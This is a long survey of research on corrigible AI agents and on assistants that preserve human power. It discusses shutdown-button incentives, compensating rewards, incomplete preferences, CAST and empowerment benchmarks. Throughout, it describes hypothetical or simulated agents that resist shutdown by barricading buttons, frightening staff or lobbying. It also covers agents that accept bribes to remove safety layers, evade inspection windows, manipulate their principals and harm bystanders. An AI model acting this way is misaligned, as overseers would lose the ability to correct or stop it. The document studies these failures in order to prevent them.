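If the robot can only leave the button alone or barricade it, it barricades it when c is below 7.75. If it can only leave the button alone or frighten the staff, it frightens them when c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove the general result. Even if an action has some drawback, a low enough shutdown payoff makes it worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a press, and a high enough payoff makes it worthwhile when it increases that chance.

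A payoff of 10 works because it equals what the robot would get by continuing. But designers would have to know this figure in advance, and it changes with the robot's situation. The margin for error also shrinks as the robot loses less by interfering. If it lost nothing by barricading the button or frightening the staff, any payoff other than exactly 10 would give it a reason to do one or the other.

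Soares and colleagues reject two simpler remedies. The first is to penalise the agent for deception and for blocking the button. The agent would still benefit from misleading people, so it would have a reason to look for methods that the penalties don't cover. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has to learn from people. In their example, an agent that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more. It is willing to learn the answer, but it still resists anyone who tries to switch it off to stop the drugging.

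Goldstein (2024) takes the opposite approach in *Shutdown seeking AI* and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. An agent that could reach its own off button would press it, so an agent that learned how to escape human control would shut down instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might do something terrible to make people press the button, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than they did. It matters less if the agent can easily reach the button, but then the agent needs some other reason to do any work before pressing it.

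### Paying the agent for what it loses

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) has the agent calculate the right payoff itself when the button is pressed. Its example is a car factory run by an agent that earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides that petrol car production should stop and presses a button, after which each new petrol car earns −2. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. Without a safety layer, the simulated agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power. With enough power, it kept the button from being pressed for the whole 25-step run.

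Holtman's safety layer adds a single payment when the public presses the button:

payment = V(normal goal) − V(goal after the press)

where V is the value the agent could expect from then on under each goal. Suppose the factory would run forever and the discount rate is 0.9. Ten petrol cars per step would be worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200, and ten electric cars would be worth 100. The payment is therefore 100, and the agent gets a total of 200 from that point whether or not the public presses the button. Lobbying costs it a car and gains it nothing. With this payment, the simulated agent never lobbied, even when one lobbying action could move the press by five steps.

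The compensating reward makes the agent indifferent to the press, so it plans roughly as if nobody will ever press the button. In one run, just before the press, it stopped production to install petrol-car equipment that it never used. In another, it would not give up a single petrol car to protect equipment it would soon need for building electric ones. Holtman therefore adds a sixth condition, which requires the agent to maintain whatever it will need to do what people want after the press. He enforces it with a large penalty.

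An indifferent agent may also tamper if doing so brings some other benefit, even a small one. When pressing or disabling the button raised production by 1 per cent for one step, the agent did one or the other. An outsider could also bribe it to delete the safety layer by offering six free petrol cars. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But Holtman notes that a penalty this large makes the agent easier to blackmail, because it would give in to even an implausible threat to its reward function.

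Holtman proves that the layer works in environments where the agent can keep its reward function intact and where nothing else reacts to which reward function it has. The proof does not cover every machine the agent might build. For instance, a machine that makes only petrol engines could keep running after the button press, because the new goal penalises only complete cars. Holtman assumes that advanced agents will want to keep control of the machines they build, since their own plans may change. This is plausible for most machines, but it means the fourth condition depends on an assumption about how agents behave.

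### Preferences that don't compare long and short lives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley changes the agent's preferences instead of its payoffs. He proved three theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard. Under mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a press later.

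Any solution has to violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley gives up *completeness*, the assumption that an agent faced with any two outcomes either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. His agent has preferences only between *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) of the same length. Such a robot would rather deliver four parcels than three before shutting down at noon, but it has no preference between either of these outcomes and delivering eight parcels before shutting down in the evening.

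This lack of preference differs from indifference. If the robot were indifferent between three parcels by noon and eight by evening, it would prefer four by noon to eight by evening, because any improvement to one of two equally good options makes it the better one. Thornley's robot still has no preference after the improvement, so small rewards can't make it prefer to run for a longer or shorter time.

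When outcomes are uncertain, the robot compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time. It rejects an option if another does at least as well for every shutdown time and better for at least one.

| | Parcels if it shuts down at noon | Parcels if it shuts down in the evening | Probability of shutdown at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Barricade it | 2 | 9 | 0.1 |

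A robot that maximised the expected number of parcels would barricade the button, because that would raise its average from 6.5 to 8.3. Thornley's robot leaves the button alone because it would deliver more parcels that way whether it shut down at noon or in the evening. The probabilities in the last column do not affect its choice, so it gains nothing by changing them.

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they let others exploit the agent. The robot might exchange four parcels by noon for eight by evening, and then exchange those for three by noon. It would end up with something worse than it started with, though it had no preference against either exchange. One reply is to add a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. The robot could then make the first exchange but not the second.

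This approach removes the need to calculate compensation, but like Holtman's it depends on interference leaving the agent worse off. The robot would barricade the button if doing so also spared it a daily inspection and so raised its deliveries to 4 by noon and 11 by evening. Designers might try to prevent this by training the robot to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could currently confirm that such a dislike was general and strong enough to rely on. The same doubt applies to training an agent to have gaps in its preferences.

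### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards the desired behaviour directly. His agent adds up five separate utility terms, with the largest weight on the first:

1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding lasting side effects, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that are unsure what state the world is in
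5. doing the task

In the one-round version, the agent can act immediately, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. The first term is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting immediately, so waiting scores 20 more on this term after weighting. If acting immediately did as well as possible on truthfulness, side effects and the task, and waiting did as badly as possible, acting immediately would gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on those terms, which is less than 20, so the agent waits.

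Nayebi's one-round theorem gives general conditions on the weights under which every optimal policy waits, keeps the switch usable, tells the truth and has the least possible impact. Within those limits, the policy does the task as well as it can. The conclusion follows closely from the assumptions, because the agent defers when it values deference most. But the theorem also shows how large the weights must be, and it holds even when people know much less than the agent or respond imperfectly.

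A second result allows for errors in the learned utility terms and in the agent's planning. If ε is the combined error, the probability that the agent fails in one round is at most Cε. The agent fails if it lies, causes a lasting side effect or doesn't wait for approval. With the weights above, and if every lasting side effect scores −0.5 or worse on the fourth term, C is 3.2, so with an error of 0.01 the probability of failure in one round is at most 3.2 per cent.

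Over T rounds, the probability of at least one failure is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where γ is the discount rate, and ε and C are adjusted to allow for future rewards. This bound is much less useful than the one-round result. Nayebi assumes that the margins between the weights are larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. His conditions on the weights make this possible only if γ is below 1/10, which means that the agent values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one. The sum in brackets then exceeds a billion after ten rounds. For agents that plan ahead, the theorem gives no guarantee, and for very short-sighted ones it requires almost perfect learning and planning.

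Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has modified. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a computer program eventually stops, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Someone could build an agent that runs a given program and disables its off switch if the program stops. A general test for corrigibility would then also decide whether the program stops, so no such test can exist. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe.

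The problem becomes more manageable if an inspector checks only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi argues that a randomised algorithm can then do the check in a reasonable time, and that a developer could prove the result to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or users' data. This check can't detect an agent that waits until the inspection is over. Random testing can also miss rare failures. An agent that disables its off switch in one run in a million will probably pass a thousand tests.

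### Corrigibility as the only goal

Holtman and Nayebi both start with an agent that has a task and add something to keep it corrigible. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this combination is unstable, because the task keeps giving the agent reasons to avoid correction. He said in an interview with Wilbin that he would instead train an agent whose only goal is corrigibility. Such an agent would make coffee or write software only because its principal had asked it to.

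Harms proposed this approach, called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), in 2024. He argued that it would make training errors easier to fix, because a mostly corrigible agent would let people correct its remaining flaws, while an agent with slightly wrong values would have reason to protect those values. He also thinks corrigibility is much simpler than human values, and therefore easier to train.

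Harms sketched a formula for it, based on the principal's power. A person has power, in his sense, if her values affect the world through her actions. To measure this, he draws two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution that favours simple values:

power = the average of v(d) − the average of v(d′)

Here d is the outcome if the person acts on v, and d′ is the outcome if she acts on v′. Both outcomes are judged by v. If anything in the world responds to her values directly rather than to her actions, it responds to v′ in both cases.

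Suppose a manager wants a parcel to go to one of three cities, each equally likely to be her favourite. Her favourite is worth 1 and the others 0. If a robot always follows her orders, the first average is 1 and the second is 1/3, so her power is 2/3. If it follows them 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other cities at random, her power is 0.7 − 1/3, or about 0.37. If it ignores her orders and sends the parcel to the favourite named in her diary, both averages are 1/3 and her power is 0, even though she always gets what she wants. Abizadeh would presumably disagree about the last case, given his example of the mafia godfather.

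An agent that maximised this measure alone could still brainwash its principal if that made her more powerful. Harms therefore multiplies two factors:

corrigibility = (increase in the principal's power) × (similarity of her values)

Both factors compare what the agent does with what would happen if it did nothing. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1. A plan that raises the manager's power by 0.6 and leaves her values alone scores 0.6, while a plan that raises her power by 0.9 but changes her values enough to reduce similarity to 0.5 scores only 0.45. The fixed distribution also gives some protection, because the agent can't raise her measured power just by changing which values she is likely to have.

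Harms warned from the start that the formula was wrong in several ways. It discourages an agent from discussing philosophy with its principal, since she might change her mind. It might also keep the agent from protecting her against manipulation by others that would otherwise change her values. When he extended the formula over many time steps, it gave the agent a reason to refuse shutdown so that it could serve her later.

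In 2025 he acknowledged a much worse fault. The formula subtracts the second average, so an agent can score well by making that average very low. Suppose the robot can also wreck the warehouse, an outcome worth −1 to the manager whatever her favourite city is. The robot reads both her diary and her order, wrecks the warehouse if they match, and follows the order if they differ.

| | Average of v(d) | Average of v(d′) | Measured power |
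|---|---|---|---|
| Robot follows every order | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Robot wrecks the warehouse if order and diary match | 1/3 | −1 | 4/3 |

The destructive robot gets twice the score of the obedient one. The calculation of v(d) draws the order and the diary independently, so they differ two times out of three. In reality, people usually order what they want, so the robot would nearly always wreck the warehouse. The similarity factor doesn't help, because destroying a warehouse doesn't necessarily change anyone's values.

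Deleting the subtracted term would remove this incentive, but the agent might then respond to an ambiguous order from the manager by pursuing whatever most possible sets of values favour, including gathering power for itself. Harms concluded that the formula is useful only as a cautionary tale. His critics and colleagues had also missed the fault, which shows how easily people can overlook a disastrous goal in a precise definition meant to describe a safe one.

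Harms still supports CAST, but he has become less confident that people could correct a partly corrigible agent step by step. A small change to a model's parameters can change its behaviour a lot, and people may fix the failures they can see without fixing the cause. In the *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms and Jeremy Gillen argue about whether aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent system behave any better on an early attempt. Gillen is sceptical. Both consider such systems an imminent threat to human survival.

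Potham and Harms (2025) applied CAST to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. They proposed training these models on examples of corrigible behaviour and on feedback from other AI systems, then testing whether the behaviour persists in larger models. This approach avoids the faulty formula because the model learns from examples that people can inspect. But the paper is a research agenda, so it provides no evidence that a model trained this way would stay corrigible once it became capable enough to resist correction.

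### When the principal orders something terrible

Harms thinks a purely corrigible agent whose principal tells it to build a biological weapon should check several times that the principal understands the consequences, and then build it. In another example, a man orders his AI servant to kill a burglar. The servant points out that death is irreversible and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but when the man insists, it kills the burglar. Harms presents these cases as a drawback of corrigibility, and would rely on giving control of such agents to wise and benevolent people.

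The principal doesn't have to include every user of the system. A company could be the principal and instruct the agent to refuse dangerous requests from customers. This would stop a customer from ordering a weapon, but not the company or anyone who took control of it.

The five original conditions require an agent to stop when someone presses the button, but not to obey every order before then. A robot could refuse to make a weapon, explain why, and still let its principal shut it down. Harms includes obedience because he regards an order as a way to correct what the agent is currently doing. If the agent is wrong to be idle, the principal should be able to correct that too.

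However, separating refusal from resistance gives only limited protection. Soares and colleagues also wanted programmers to be able to change an agent's goals, so a principal whose agent refuses to build a weapon could retrain it until it agrees. The refusal would delay the principal and could give others time to intervene, but a corrigible agent could not use force or deception to make the delay permanent.

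Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can satisfy his one-round conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, or violate them and do good. To guarantee that his agent does no harm on average, he has to assume that its overseer always stops an action when shutdown would be better. That assumption fails if the overseer is malicious, tired, or unable to understand what the agent proposes to do.

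### When the agent can change what the principal wants

An agent that can't touch the button may still be able to influence the person who presses it. Holtman's compensating reward removes one motive for this, since the agent gains nothing by changing when the button is pressed. But the agent may have other motives, which indifference to the button does not remove. For example, a factory agent could persuade people to work longer hours or abandon a safety rule because it would then produce more cars.

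A rule against lying still allows a good deal of manipulation. Suppose a robot knows that its manager will keep it running if she hears about its delivery record, and switch it off if she hears about its accidents. Both reports are true, but she has time for only one. Nayebi replies that his fourth term would penalise true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible results. This helps only if that term's auxiliary goals cover what the manager would lose. The robot may also have no neutral choice, because saying nothing could influence her too.

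Harms illustrates the problem with a man who gets drunk every Friday. His AI servant expects that drinking will make him less able to correct it. It also expects that he would be grateful afterwards if it secretly gave him a drug that stopped him from wanting alcohol. Harms thinks the servant should tell him its concern and then accept his decision. The drug might increase his power in the long run, but the servant would be making the decision for him.

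The case is harder when the principal asks for the change. A manager might say that she wants to enjoy exercise by the next day, but also that she doesn't trust a machine to alter her brain. Harms would have the agent follow her instruction and leave her brain alone, even if her distrust were mistaken. An agent that acted on its own estimate of her deeper wishes might alter her brain anyway. If it were confident enough in that estimate, it might also ignore an order to shut down.

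All these answers depend on distinguishing manipulation from ordinary influence, and nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of that distinction. Comparing people's values with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing treats a good argument the same as brainwashing. Impact penalties had similar trouble distinguishing harmful changes from beneficial ones. Corrigibility was supposed to remove the need to specify human values in advance. Harms maintains that it still does, because the agent could learn enough about those values to avoid disturbing them. But the agent would then need to understand human values fairly well before people could safely rely on it to accept correction.

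### Full deference or good values of its own

These cases lead to a disagreement about whether a powerful agent should have values that can conflict with its principal's orders. Harms thinks it should not, because any second goal could give the agent a reason to escape control. If an agent cares about kindness as well as correction, it may decide that letting people retrain it would be unkind to those it could otherwise help. Even an agent designed to protect people's power might let them pause it but resist being destroyed.

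Full deference has a drawback, because whether the agent does harm then depends on its principal. A fully deferential agent would warn a dictator or a terrorist about the risks and then help them, whereas an agent with decent values might refuse. Harms himself describes fully deferential agents as "amoral" and the whole plan as "extremely dangerous", and told Wilbin that it would be much wiser to slow down AI development if possible.

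Harms's case against independent values is strongest if small errors in them would be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that they would be, because a superintelligent agent would pursue even slightly wrong goals to extremes. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that a system can be safe without having long-term goals that people would be happy for it to pursue to extremes. It presents imperfect values as less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially in systems of intermediate capability. If an agent's values mainly lead it to refuse certain tasks, and it has no large project of its own to protect, a mistake in those values may deprive its principal of some useful work but need not lead to a struggle for control.

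For such systems, it seems better to let an agent refuse harmful orders but never let it resist shutdown or retraining. People can correct a mistaken refusal afterwards, but they may not be able to undo a weapon attack or regain control of an agent that has disabled its off switch. Harms's objection still has some force, since an agent that cares enough about an outcome to refuse an order may also care enough to resist retraining. Whether training can reliably produce agents that refuse harmful orders but accept retraining is an empirical question, and none of the theorems about shutdown settles it.

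## The requirement to support a person's power

An assistant that accepts every correction can still leave its principal less able to do things without it. Some researchers therefore propose that an assistant should preserve or increase what a person can do, whatever that person wants. Their argument has three premises: people's goals are hard to infer, AI systems can change those goals, and having more options helps with most goals.

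### Why aim at options instead of goals

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe two ways an assistant can infer the wrong goal. People may not act as its model of them predicts, or their real goal may be missing from the list it considers. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. It would do better to open both B and C. Opening A or D as well would add nothing, because the person can't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C. Even a correct guess can go out of date because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, people's goals change.

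The assistant may itself change a person's goals. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) object in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that safety researchers usually judge an AI system by whether its actions match what people intend, as though the system could not affect those intentions. A system that aims to satisfy people could instead steer them towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

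The claim that options help with most goals resembles Turner and colleagues' results on POWER, applied to a person instead of an AI. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a version for empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about later states. They assume that the person's goal is equally likely to be any of a wide range of reward functions, that the person chooses better actions with higher probability, and that every state is reachable in the long run. If the discount rate is close enough to 1, then

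average reward ≥ (e/β) × √empowerment

where e is about 2.72 and β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. But the average covers all the goals a person might have had, so an assistant can raise this minimum while making things worse for someone with one particular goal.

### Assistants that clear the way

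Du and colleagues gave their assistant the sum of two rewards:

reward = R(s) + c × (the person's empowerment in state s)

R(s) covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. In the first test, a simulated person stood on a grid with a heavy block on each side and walked towards a goal square whenever there was a gap. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. The table gives results over 100 trials, including the average number of steps in successful trials.

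| How the assistant chose its moves | Person reached the goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither did anything useful for the rest of the trial. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the person's way. But when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one, goal inference always succeeded and took about half as many steps.

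Du and colleagues then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment during play would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each moment and gave the copilot an extra reward for the spread of final positions. Players landed 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one that lacked the extra reward. The copilot with the extra reward had learned to slow and steady the craft, though players' comments suggested that this reduced their sideways control.

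Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in more complex environments, so they trained neural networks to estimate effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game, where its partner was a program that imitated human players.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Inferring the partner's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Acting at random |
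|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then followed that choice by adding another onion to the same pot instead of finishing the dish in a second pot that was nearly full. The new method scored best in all three kitchens, but it beat random help by much less than it beat the older method, which did worse than random help in each kitchen.

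### Language models that leave decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to assistants that suggest the next piece of code as someone programs. Its method, Empower, relies on an inequality instead of calculating how much each suggestion would increase the programmer's empowerment. The information that the programmer's next word carries about later code cannot exceed the uncertainty about that word. If a language model can confidently predict what the programmer will write, then writing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well write it.

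To train the assistant, the researchers cut an existing program at a random point and used a language model to calculate the probability of the text that came next. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to produce that text and then stop. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.3. The total probability is 0.91 after three words and 0.27 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

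The inequality shows only that a word that is easy to predict carries little information. A word that is hard to predict may not matter either, so the assistant would stop for an arbitrary variable name as readily as for the choice of an algorithm.

In the main test, larger language models played the programmer on 554 competition problems. They could accept or reject each of the assistant's suggestions and then add a few words of their own. The researchers compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random length.

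| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Solved with Empower | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six comparisons with other kinds of help, but none included a simulated programmer working alone. The results therefore don't show whether Empower is better than no help.

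The researchers also asked 18 people to solve a problem with two assistants, Empower and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion, without telling them which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), and these were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. These results measure how well people liked the help rather than how much more they could do with it.

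### When recommendations change what a person wants

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect agency as a separate objective, alongside doing what people intend. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals available to her that promote her well-being. The value of each goal, f(g), reflects both how good it is and how able she is to achieve it. The system should choose the action with the highest total of

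(expected approval, given what she intends) + (the sum, over her goals, of U × f(g) after the action)

U is 1 for any goal that is at least as valuable as before. For a goal that has lost value, U is ζ, a number the designers choose to penalise the loss. Mitelut and colleagues would ideally apply this to everyone the action affects.

The formula is flawed because it adds no extra penalty for the worst losses, those in which a goal is destroyed. Suppose a manager has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 12. If the action also reduced the other to 4 and ζ were 0.1, the sum would be 12 + 0.4 = 12.4 instead of 16, so the damage would be penalized. But if the action destroyed the other goal, the sum would be 12 whatever ζ was, because ζ would be multiplied by zero. Subtracting a penalty based on the amount lost would fix this. At 3 points for each point lost, the total would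 be 12 − 15 = −3, which is lower than the 10 the manager would have if the system did nothing.

Someone also has to decide which goals promote well-being. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They think AI systems will increasingly have to make these evaluations, because people can't foresee the effects of very complex actions. But a system that judged goals badly could remove an option that someone valued without counting it as a loss.

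Their simulation shows how agency might erode even if a system is truthful and knows exactly what a person values. The simulated person repeatedly chooses among four activities that are equally rewarding in the long run, and the value she places on each one drifts at random. Without an AI system, she kept choosing all four over 10,000 steps. The researchers then added a system that recommended whichever activity she currently valued most, and each recommendation raised that activity's value to her. The increase was only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but she ended up choosing one activity almost exclusively.

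Small influences can have this effect because random changes partly cancel out, while repeated nudges in one direction add up. If each random change were 1 up or down, a value would typically end up about 100 from its starting point after 10,000 steps. A nudge of 0.005 in one direction at every step would add 50. This influence is an assumption of the model, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real recommendations affect people. It does show why the person might never object, since each recommendation matches what she wants at the time.

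The result also shows a gap in the argument for supporting options. All four activities remained available throughout, and her potential empowerment, the most her actions could determine, did not shrink. An assistant could therefore preserve every option and still change which ones she wants. Her effective empowerment would fall as her choices became more predictable, but it would also fall if she had simply found something she liked.

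Mitelut and colleagues prevented the loss in a further simulation by limiting how much the system could change the value of each activity. In practice, such a limit would require a way to distinguish harmful influence from ordinary advice, a difficulty that also arises in defining manipulation for corrigible agents.

### How chatbots treat their users

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they regard as supporting human agency. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another scored the tested models' replies by deducting points for specific faults.

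| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | asks for a decision on a major life choice and plans to act on it | 39.2% |
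| Encourage learning | asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The models came from five developers, and no developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. They scored 59.5 per cent for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's. Newer models were not always better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

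Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as targets, partly because people disagree about what supports agency. A model that tells a user who loves palindromes how much money they would lose may be giving useful advice, but it is penalised in the test for steering the user. When 468 people rated some of the replies, their ratings agreed with each other less than the scoring model's ratings agreed with their average. Each test also covers only one reply, so it cannot detect influence that builds up over many conversations.

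Real conversations provide more direct evidence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. A conversation rarely reveals all this, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm:

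- *Reality distortion*: the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information, for example by telling a user that ordinary glitches prove a conspiracy against them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user relies on the assistant to decide what is right or wrong.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

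Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe forms, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The other two forms each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

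Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of harm from reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and from action distortion in 0.018 per cent. They regard these figures as minimums, since people may not return to tell a chatbot about their regrets. However, a language model classified the conversations. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale, but for events this rare even a few mistakes could change the rates considerably.

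In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed. The higher approval is concerning if developers train assistants on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering one.

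Sharma and colleagues explicitly count what happens to people rather than what people are able to do, so their study does not measure power as an ability. Someone who sends messages written by a chatbot, for example, may still be able to write her own. What happens to people and what they are able to do are related when an assistant misleads someone. She has as many options as before, but is less likely to achieve her goal.

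### When options are a burden or a danger

People often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then go on holiday to fewer places. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment might try to stop them. Du and colleagues saw a small version of this in Lunar Lander. When they put too much weight on empowerment, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering. A hovering craft can go almost anywhere, unlike a landed one, but players wanted to land.

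One reply is to combine support for options with information about the person's goal, as Du and colleagues suggest. This works only as well as the assistant can infer the goal, and they wanted to avoid relying on that inference. A better reply is to limit what the assistant may do to a person's options without requiring it to maximise them. Suppose a manager wants to sign a five-year contract with one haulage company. An assistant that maximised her options would delay the contract. An assistant that only had to avoid removing her options against her wishes would draw it up, because she had decided to give up the alternatives.

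Having many options can also be tiring. An assistant that presents forty haulage companies may help less than one that recommends three. The programmers who tried Empower preferred the assistant that made fewer suggestions. Delegating part of a choice need not disempower a person. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can reasonably defer to others, provided the results still reflect their own values.

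Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that supporting a user's agency could help that person threaten cybersecurity or biosecurity. The ability to make a weapon can raise a person's empowerment just as the ability to make a vaccine can. An assistant therefore needs a separate limit, based on a judgement about harm, on which abilities it will provide.

### Harm to bystanders

An assistant can also increase one person's power at someone else's expense. Myers and colleagues warn that their objective could be deliberately reversed to hold back a political opponent. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how this can happen by accident in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to their own goals, and the assistant learned to help only the user. They counted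 the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure is the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment. Goal inference did no better than empowerment in any row, and much worse in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it.

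The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped behind a box in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. The second case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. With no assistant, the bystander would have stayed trapped. The reported rates therefore depend on the baseline, as impact penalties do, and might be different if the baseline were no assistant.

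A natural remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user also reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, and they note that no choice of weights is objectively correct. The assistant also needs information about what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

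## The requirement to protect the power of many people at once

Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that gives an extra bit of empowerment far more weight when it goes to someone with two options than to someone with a thousand. An assistant that adds up people's empowerment would weight both equally. They build their objective in stages, from one person's chance of attaining one goal up to the long-term power of everyone the assistant affects. At each stage they list axioms and prove which formulas satisfy them. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), introduced the objective with less formal arguments and a small simulation.

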